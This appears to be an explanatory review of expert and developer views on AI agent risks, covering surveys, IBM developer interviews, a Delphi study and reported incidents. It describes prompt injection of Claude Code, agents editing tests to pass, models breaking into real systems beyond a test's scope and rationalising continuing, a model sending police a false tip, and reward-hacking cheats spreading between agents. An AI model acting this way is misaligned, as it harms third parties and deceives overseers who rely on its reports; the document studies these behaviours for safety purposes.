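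Several agents aren't necessarily better than one, even for a single owner. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment that varied only how agents coordinated, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. They concluded that capable models can stop benefiting from collaboration, which counts against treating agentic AI, in the narrow sense, as a more advanced stage that AI agents will develop into.

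### What AI researchers thought in late 2024

For its report, AAAI also surveyed its community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and the chapter on agents gives percentages but not the number of people who answered. That number may have been 167, since 68.86% is 115 out of 167, 54.49% is 91 out of 167, and all the other figures on agents except one also match a whole number of people out of 167. If so, only about 35% of the respondents answered the questions on agents, and they were probably the ones most interested in the topic.

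| Multi-agent systems that use language models | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| **Promising uses** | |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 68.86% |
| Distributed decision-making | 54.49% |
| Social simulations | 41.32% |
| **Obstacles** | |
| Mismatch between a model's general knowledge and the system's specific needs | 59.88% |
| Lack of interpretability (people can't tell why the system does what it does) | 59.28% |
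| Security risks | 50.90% |

Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The same people may therefore have seen promise in these systems and worried about their security.

Respondents were less united on whether such systems are needed. AAAI reports that 51.5% considered multi-agent approaches to language models "essential for sustainable AI", while 42.33% "disagree that they introduce unnecessary complexity". Taken literally, both groups were defending these systems. But AAAI presents the figures as a debate, so it may have meant that 42.33% found the systems needlessly complex, and the published wording doesn't settle the question. The figures shouldn't be read as two sides of a single vote, because they seem to come from separate questions. The other percentages fit a total of 167 respondents, but 42.33% equals 69 out of 163.

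The written comments were more openly critical. Several respondents asked whether language models were essential to multi-agent systems or just a current trend, and some preferred hybrid systems in which these models play a limited part.

The chapter dates from late 2024 and describes an "explosion" of start-ups hoping to sell agents at the time, so the survey reflects opinion at about that time. Wooldridge co-chaired the chapter, so it also isn't fully independent of the complaint by La Malfa and colleagues. He discussed the subject again in a video with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the four scales of agency, and Kartik Talamadupula of Oracle, which AIhub's *AAAI Presidential Panel Zoom* (2026) dates to January 2026. Smith's article *AAAI presidential panel* (June 2026) lists the topics, including what is really different about the modern notion of an agentic AI system and the questions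 that language models raise about efficiency, complexity and trust.

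## The risks experts see in AI agents

Most of the risks that specialists name apply to both single agents and teams of agents, although teams can also fail in ways that a single agent can't. The shared risks arise largely because an agent acts directly, so it may delete a file or make a payment before anyone checks the action.

### How acting creates risk

Long tasks give errors more chances to ruin the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, one mistake spoils the whole task, and mistakes are independent. The agent then completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Real agents can do better or worse than this. They can repair some mistakes, as Claude Code would if a test showed that its first edit to auth.ts had failed. But they can also treat an early mistake as a fact and build every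 later step on it.

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agents at IBM, and several described this problem. One, who worked on an agent for IT systems, set a minimum performance score of 80% to stop errors from cascading. The developer thought that an agent scoring below 80% would harm the system it was supposed to help.

Access is another source of risk. An agent needs access to files, accounts or other programs to do its job, and it can do harm with that access, sometimes by mistake. IBM's security staff flagged one agent for trying to delete the root folder, which contains all the other folders on a computer.

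An outsider can also steer an agent through the text it reads. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of input, so it may follow a command hidden in the page. Engineers call this "prompt injection". Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic said the software was working as designed.

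Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can read a confidential sales database and also search the web could leak a customer's details by typing them into a search. One IBM team therefore barred its agent from using those two tools together.

Agents may also go past the limits people meant to set when pursuing a goal. Developers often write these limits into the prompt, alongside the task. For example, a user might tell Claude Code to get all the tests to pass without changing them. If the agent can't find the fault, it could still make the tests pass by editing them, with only the written instruction to prevent it. A limit built into the software, such as a locked file, doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. One of the IBM developers complained that agents could break their written rules, so that the constraints "are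 not really constraints".

When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so failures can spread. The second agent may be unable to check what it receives. Even if it can, it may run on the same model and be prone to the same mistake, which makes it a poor substitute for an independent reviewer.

Finally, it can be hard to hold anyone to account for what an agent does. People may not be able to work out why it acted, especially if nobody recorded each step. Responsibility may also be divided. One of the IBM systems combined agents from several teams, and its developer had trouble telling whose part had failed. The developers also disagreed about holding users responsible. One called the agent "just a tool" and would blame the office worker who used it badly, while another didn't want employees fired over an agent's mistake.

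### A collection of expert contributions

*AI Agents and Agentic Systems*, by Hughes, Dwivedi and 18 co-authors, collects experts' views on what agents could do for organisations and what might go wrong. It appeared in the *Journal of Computer Information Systems* in April 2025. The abstract says the article draws on "multi-expert perspectives" but doesn't explain how the organisers chose the experts.

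Hughes and colleagues conclude that agents hold great promise and that organisations need strong governance to use them well. The main challenges they name are working out who is accountable for decisions that people and agents share, connecting agents to older computer systems, and dealing with bias.

The individual contributions differ mostly in subject. According to *AI Agents and Agentic Systems*, a summary from one author's Indian business school, IIMB, some contributors consider how agents could flatten hierarchies and reshape business processes. Others write about leadership, workplace culture or governance, and several stress explainability, sustainability and public trust. The summary also lists legal uncertainty about liability and personhood, job losses, and heavy demands on energy and data infrastructure. It doesn't mention any contributors contradicting each other.

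That doesn't mean the contributors agree. Someone who writes about leadership and never mentions energy hasn't said whether energy use is a serious problem. Signing a joint conclusion also doesn't show how strongly each author holds it, or which risk they would tackle first with a limited budget. To measure agreement, the organisers would have had to ask all the contributors to rate the same list of risks, as in a Delphi study.

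### What product developers put first

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 people from different product teams at IBM, most often in customer support, information technology and corporate services. All of them had worked on user-facing agents and tried to reduce those agents' risks.

Before the interview, each developer was given a list of eight principles, including fairness, accountability and reliability, and chose the three that most concerned them for their product. They then rated how relevant the risks tied to those three principles were to the product. The researchers randomly picked five of the risks each developer had rated relevant, and the developer ranked them during the interview and explained the order.

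Because each developer ranked a different set, the study has no overall ranking. It does count how many developers raised each concern when they discussed their chosen principles:

| Concern | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of company secrets or personal data | 14 |
| Attacks on connected tools and data, or damage to them | 10 |
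| Agents breaking their written rules | 8 |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for actions | 8 |
| Errors accumulating across parts of a system | 7 |
| Delays accumulating across parts of a system | 4 |
| Outsiders gaining access to the agent | 3 |

Lee and colleagues link several of these concerns to features that make a system more agentic. Autonomy lets an agent break its rules, and complex goals lead to longer tasks with more room for error. An agent that adapts to circumstances may handle the same request differently the next time. This fits the idea of an agentic profile, in which each dimension brings its own risks.

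Developers gave several reasons for ranking a risk as urgent. Fourteen prioritized risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 prioritized risks that might put users off, and 12 prioritized failures that could be severe once the product was in use. Eleven mentioned the consequences of breaking regulations, and nine mentioned the demands of clients or current business goals. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, ranked invented answers high because they could cost users a lot of money. Another postponed work on the risk that the agent would exploit its users' trust because that problem came later in the product's road map.

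Developers also gave higher ranks to some risks they didn't know how to fix. One put leaks of company data near the top because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways. Risks with an easy remedy tended to rank lower, so a low rank could mean that a developer considered the risk under control rather than harmless.

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider effects such as job losses and threats to users' privacy. The questionnaire's wording probably contributed to this result, since the researchers asked what concerned the developers "for their product". Fourteen developers did raise leaks of secrets or personal data, but privacy seems to have mattered most when a client or a regulator cared about it. The sample is also limited because it came from one company, and people who already work on reducing risks are probably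 more aware of them than other developers.

### Making agents safer by making them less agentic

Many of the developers' remedies restricted the features that had made their products agents. Fifteen limited how far the agent could adapt, for instance by fixing some of its actions or responses in advance. Eight restricted its tools, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One team replaced much of its agent's freedom with a "predefined workflow", so the product may no longer have been an agent by Anthropic's definition.

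This creates a conflict between safety and usefulness, which some researchers use to argue against building fully autonomous agents at all. A developer quoted by Lee and colleagues said that the more the team limited the tools, the less value the product had. Twenty-two of the 35 mentioned the work of building and maintaining controls, and 15 described risks in parts of the system that they considered another team's responsibility.

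Some controls are themselves language models, such as a second model that checks whether the first completed its task correctly. Seventeen developers worried that such controls behave inconsistently. One pointed out that adding an unpredictable checker to an unpredictable agent introduces another point of failure.

### Security and accuracy in a larger survey

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked a much larger group about agents. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that in the site's 2025 survey, 87% were worried about the accuracy of agents' output and 81% about security and privacy. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on a shorter survey in May 2026, found that accuracy and security were still the two main concerns, although fewer people felt strongly about them:

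| | 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree that accuracy is a barrier to using agents | 57% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that security is a barrier | 56% | 44% |
| Use AI agents | 31% | 59% |

Experience with agents may have reassured people, but better models or a different mix of respondents could also explain the change. Our World in Data points out that people who answer Stack Overflow's surveys aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see them. Without answers from the same people in both years, we can't tell from the figures whether anyone changed their mind.

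Developers seem to have limited trust in agents. In May 2026, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, according to Stack Overflow. Architects and students were more worried than others about accuracy and security, while engineering managers were less worried.

### Where academics and builders differ

Academics and builders both name accountability as a problem, but they tend to mean different things by it. Hughes and colleagues focus on how organisations attribute decisions that people and agents make together, while the developers at IBM are often concerned with records. One explained that if the team can't reproduce an output, it is hard to fix whatever went wrong.

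The two groups differ more on effects outside the product. The collection by Hughes and colleagues covers jobs, workplace culture and energy use, which the IBM developers rarely treated as main concerns. Lee and colleagues contrast the developers' priorities with a survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries, in which job availability and privacy were among the public's top worries about AI. They think developers' procedures for identifying risks are organised around making a product work, so wider harms have few chances to come up. They don't claim that the developers were unaware of these harms.

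Some of the difference also comes from the questions. Hughes and colleagues asked what agents would do to industries and organisations, while Lee and colleagues asked about one product at a time. A professor who had to release a banking agent next month might also worry first about wrong account balances. Academics consider security too. In the AAAI survey, whose respondents mostly worked in academia, about half of those who answered the question saw security risks as an obstacle to multi-agent systems built on language models.

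### Agents on real systems in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic published several accounts of its models taking unintended actions on real systems. The account of the most serious incidents began in July with *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer analysis, after a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

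All four incidents took place in security tests built by an outside partner. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

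Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept working on the task even when this could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. One model identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the exercise. Another stopped once it identified the systems it was attacking as real. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack.

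These incidents support the worry that agents will pursue goals past their limits, though nobody had stated most of those limits. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran one model with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clear instructions would therefore have helped in that case, but another model changed its behaviour only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

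Some evidence also supports the worry about compounding errors. Anthropic showed fresh copies of one model the individual results that the original had received during its incident. Without the earlier history, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the results came from a real system. This suggests that the original's earlier actions and conclusions affected how it read new evidence, although a single case can't show how often this happens.

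Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have noticed the incidents. One type, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. Other safeguards, including monitors that block actions as they happen, would have done better.

The incidents also show how hard it can be to assign responsibility. A partner built the tests, Anthropic ran its models in them, and the models chose the actions. In July, Anthropic thought the events were closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' own behaviour was also at fault, and had arranged for METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

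A model can also behave this way when testers give it internet access deliberately, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the tests covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026). In nine of 43 runs, about a fifth, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Here too the model's usual security safeguards were switched off, so the figure doesn't measure how often a customer's agent would do the same.

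Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also from October, describes other cases in which models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, or worked around restrictions on access to data and web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

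In one incident, a model was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. Because of that gap, the model could send the tip without unusual skill or a hostile user. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

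None of this shows agents pursuing goals of their own. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no objective beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents. Evidence that agents do pursue their own goals comes mostly from constructed scenarios. Anthropic has described case studies in which models acted on their own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. Those results justify continuing to look for such behaviour in real use, but they don't establish how common it is there.

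### Cheating that spreads between agents

Each break-in involved one model working alone, so we can't tell from them whether bad behaviour spreads between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested this directly. "Reward hacking" means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

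Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. For example, a test might wrongly expect a program to answer 5 when it adds 2 and 2. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. It could also cheat by adding a special rule that returned 5 for that sum, although the instructions forbade this.

When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

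A single accepted cheat was often enough. One experiment varied the number in the record for three of OpenAI's models:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with four of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Some of the cheating in teams therefore came from the instructions, not from other agents.

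Catching a cheat didn't fully stop other agents from copying it. Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Whether a cheat is marked as accepted evidently matters, perhaps because agents treat acceptance as permission. But a rejected cheat still shows an agent code that passes the test, which Vaid thinks may also explain some of the copying.

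Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 with one message that named the faulty test and the rule, and to two with a second message. Timing seems to matter, because 82% still cheated after a warning when the cheat had already been accepted in the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the code had an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents that Vaid had planted posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%.

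These results strongly support the worry that failures spread between agents, but not for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for Anthropic's models generally, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

The effect was much weaker when a new agent took over between problems. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore contain some of the spread.

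Vaid's tasks all involved programming with one faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself. Researchers can't tell from these results how often a first cheat appears among agents that companies use, or whether agents that handle invoices or medical records would copy one another in the same way. Hughes and colleagues' article raises wider worries, including that agents could eliminate jobs or flatten hierarchies. To test these, researchers would have to spend several years comparing firms that adopt agents with similar firms that don't.

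## What large expert panels agree and disagree about

In a Delphi study that appeared in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues measured how far 272 specialists agreed about 24 risks. They asked how much harm each risk could do by 2030, who was most exposed to it, and who was most responsible for dealing with it. In a smaller survey from 2025, AI researchers and engineers answered questions about the beliefs behind their views on catastrophic risk.

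### How the Delphi study worked

The researchers recruited their panel in four ways. They emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, and asked experts to nominate colleagues. They also posted a self-nomination form online and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two routes, where 163 of 826 invited experts (20%) completed the survey. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and 228 of the 272 had both.

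Of the people in the regional breakdown, 79% were from North America or Europe, and only two were from Africa. Universities were the most common employer, and nine people worked at companies that build the most advanced models. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank didn't influence the analysis.

About a fifth of the panel dropped out before the third round ended in November 2025. The later questionnaires already contained each person's earlier answers, so keeping an opinion took less effort than changing it.

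The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which is based on 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. As many as 163 people could rate a lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 could rate environmental harm.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Someone who expected a risk to cause dozens of deaths, but thought it might do far worse, could put 70 points on "substantial", 20 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these three:

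| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
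| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### The risks closest to agency

The table below covers the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, plus misalignment (AI that acts against human goals or values). The percentages are the panel's average estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

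| Risk | Experts who could rate it | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm from people who deliberately use AI as a tool. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both.

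Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, they expected every risk to be less severe, but still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe on average. Three of these are in the table, and the other two were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues can't tell why estimates for the gravest risks fell most. The experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or the estimates may have fallen more because they started higher.

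The list includes two other risks closely connected with agents. "Multi-agent risks", which 109 experts could rate, are conflict, collusion and spreading failures among interacting AI systems. "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which 127 could rate, means people handing key decisions to AI and losing control over their own lives. "Agency" here means people's agency, whether or not AI systems have any. Neither risk was among the five most severe. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was between 5% and 10% for each.

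Some experts thought these two risks were linked. One feared that people would depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to switch them off when something went wrong. Another saw multi-agent systems mainly as a catalyst for other risks, such as coordinated cyberattacks, and thought controls on individual systems could reduce much of the danger. If that is right, an expert who gave multi-agent risks a low rating might only have counted the same harm under another risk.

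Research on these interactions also has support outside the Delphi panel. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked high. The ranking multiplied each topic's importance by its tractability, so respondents apparently thought this work was both important and feasible.

In their comments on misalignment, experts again disagreed about what an agent is. The survey described this risk as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and some experts objected that AI systems have no goals of their own. Another expert replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's live database while carrying out a larger task for its user. The expert was willing to call the deletion an AI goal, even if the agent hadn't acquired it the way a person would.

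This reply reflects the functional view, while the objection resembles Xing and colleagues' argument that current systems lack genuine agency. Two experts could therefore expect the same deletion and the same damage but rate misalignment differently, because only one of them would count the deletion as misalignment.

### How to read the percentages

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, says that 18 of the risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, but the paper itself treats the percentages as a summary of the experts' beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

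The averages also don't show how much individuals differed. The average is 20% if ten people all answer 20%, but also if five answer zero and five answer 40%, in which case they disagree about whether the danger is real. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual answers can lie far outside it.

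Readers also can't simply combine the risks, because they aren't independent. A single disaster could involve dangerous capabilities, a cyberattack and a failure of governance. Treating eighteen risks of 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85), but the panel never estimated that overall chance.

The word "catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is not the chance of a million deaths. Experts commenting on fraud and cyberattacks treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because they add up to $100 billion over five years. Another expert pointed out that the threshold would be met if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, even if society gained overall.

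Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. If the scale is taken literally, $100 billion in losses is comparable to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after trying the survey on six experts, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to choose.

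The panel agreed much less about which risks to worry about most. In a separate question, each expert could choose up to three risks from the whole list. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%).

### Who is exposed and who should act

Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it, both on a scale from 1 to 5. A group is vulnerable if it depends on or interacts with AI and would suffer if the harm occurred, including indirectly. Responsibility combines a duty to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm.

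The experts considered users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose models usually got 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data usually got 2. The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries.

Experts' median responsibility ratings for most risks were 4 or 5 for general-purpose developers and for governance bodies such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. Median ratings for members of the public were 2 or 3. One expert said the public lacks the agency and leverage to reduce these risks. Another held developers responsible because they choose a model's design and default settings.

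The same mismatch exists in aviation, where passengers are exposed to crashes that only manufacturers, engineers and regulators can prevent. Saeri and colleagues worry that the mismatch in AI gives developers a weak incentive to act, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. The survey didn't test this explanation, although several experts mentioned competitive pressure in their comments.

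A minority wanted to put more responsibility on deployers, the companies that build AI into their products or use it in their own work. One expert compared chatbot makers to makers of solar cells, who aren't expected to look after coal miners who lose their jobs. On this view, a call centre should take care of the staff it replaces with chatbots. Another expert thought the panel blamed developers for things that only deployers control, perhaps because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are both developers and deployers.

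One expert also wanted to hold infrastructure providers highly responsible for multi-agent risks. Agents often send tool requests over networks that these companies run, so the companies could require proof of who sent each sensitive request.

### When ratings count as consensus

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule to the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. According to the main text, at least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. They didn't apply a consensus rule to the severity estimates, so "experts agree that the risk is 21.5%" would misreport the study.

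Suppose 40 experts rate how responsible general-purpose developers are for some risk:

| | Rate 5 | Rate 4 | Rate 3 | Median | Within one point | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 26 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | Yes |
| Panel B | 22 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | 22 of 40 (55%) | No |

The panels have the same median and the same number of experts within one point of it. Panel B fails only because four people chose 4 instead of 5. If two more members of Panel A had chosen 3 instead of 4, it would have failed too, with 35 of 40 (87.5%) within one point.

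The paper is inconsistent about the second condition. Its supplement requires only that more than 50% of ratings fall on the median, and its chart captions mention only the 90% condition. Panel B would reach consensus under either version. Some results marked as consensus may therefore not meet the strictest rule.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of risk and group with a median vulnerability of 5, the top of the scale, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

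Part of this difference may come from the rule. When the median is 5, at least half the ratings must be 5, because 5 is the top of the scale, so the experts are already close to meeting the second condition. Ratings around a median of 3 can spread in both directions. If 12 experts choose 2, 16 choose 3 and 12 choose 4, all 40 are within one point of the median, but only 40% are on it. The 90% condition has the opposite effect, because it allows three different ratings around a median of 3 but only two at a median of 5.

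### Facts, values and the worst outcomes

Saeri and colleagues consider the remaining disagreement about vulnerability largely a matter of fact rather than values, because it concerns who uses AI and what happens to them when it fails.

They consider disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values. Two experts may know exactly how an infrastructure provider carries messages between agents and still disagree about whether it should answer for the harm those agents do. One may think responsibility belongs to whoever is closest to the harm, and the other that it extends to everyone who made the harm possible.

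On severity, the experts typically expected "substantial" harm but disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, where their estimates varied widely. They could start from past losses when estimating a risk such as cybercrime. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by misalignment or dangerous capabilities, so they had little to calibrate those estimates against.

The distinction is useful, but the experts' comments don't always fit it. One expert argued that users aren't really exposed to attacks on AI systems, because attackers target developers and deployers, even though users suffer the consequences. More data on attacks wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about the meaning of "vulnerable". Some disagreement about responsibility was factual, such as whether developers can technically stop their models from polluting the supply of information.

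The word "responsible" caused a similar problem. One expert rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for addressing AI-enabled fraud, and compared them to judges, who aren't responsible for the crimes they punish. This expert thought a regulator's job is to make others address the risk. Someone who gave regulators the top rating might want them to do the same thing.

Saeri and colleagues accept that another Delphi round might not settle these disputes. They suggest adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them.

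### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025) tried to find the beliefs that divide AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

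About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows seven of them:

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
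| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
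| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first three statements tended to go together. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could switch off a badly behaved system. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". In the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems develop drives of their own and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

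These are groups of correlated beliefs, and Field didn't sort the respondents into two camps. Someone could hold parts of both views, for example expecting AI to develop a drive for self-preservation but thinking engineers will still be able to turn it off.

Field emphasises the points on which most respondents agreed, above all that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because someone can think researchers should be concerned and still think the danger is small. Since 77% agreed with the statement and 43% thought people generally overstate the risks, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

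Safety researchers' average support for the idea that AI welfare may matter is about one point higher than that of the other two groups, although Field also describes support for this idea as similar across the groups.

Field suspects that many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

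However, the causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Some of the correlations are also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, one of them by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them changed opinions much. This is a further reason to doubt that people were sceptical mainly because they had never met the basic arguments, though a short passage can't replace a real education in the subject. Field takes the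 result as a sign that the two views are coherent and hard to shift.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

Both studies probably attracted people with an unusual interest in AI risk. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may be especially worried about the risks in their own fields. They tried to recruit a varied panel, and they argue that only people who know a risk well can distinguish it from 23 others. One result suggests that specialists don't always exaggerate the risks they study. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns, but the people who knew most about it ranked it only twentieth for severity.

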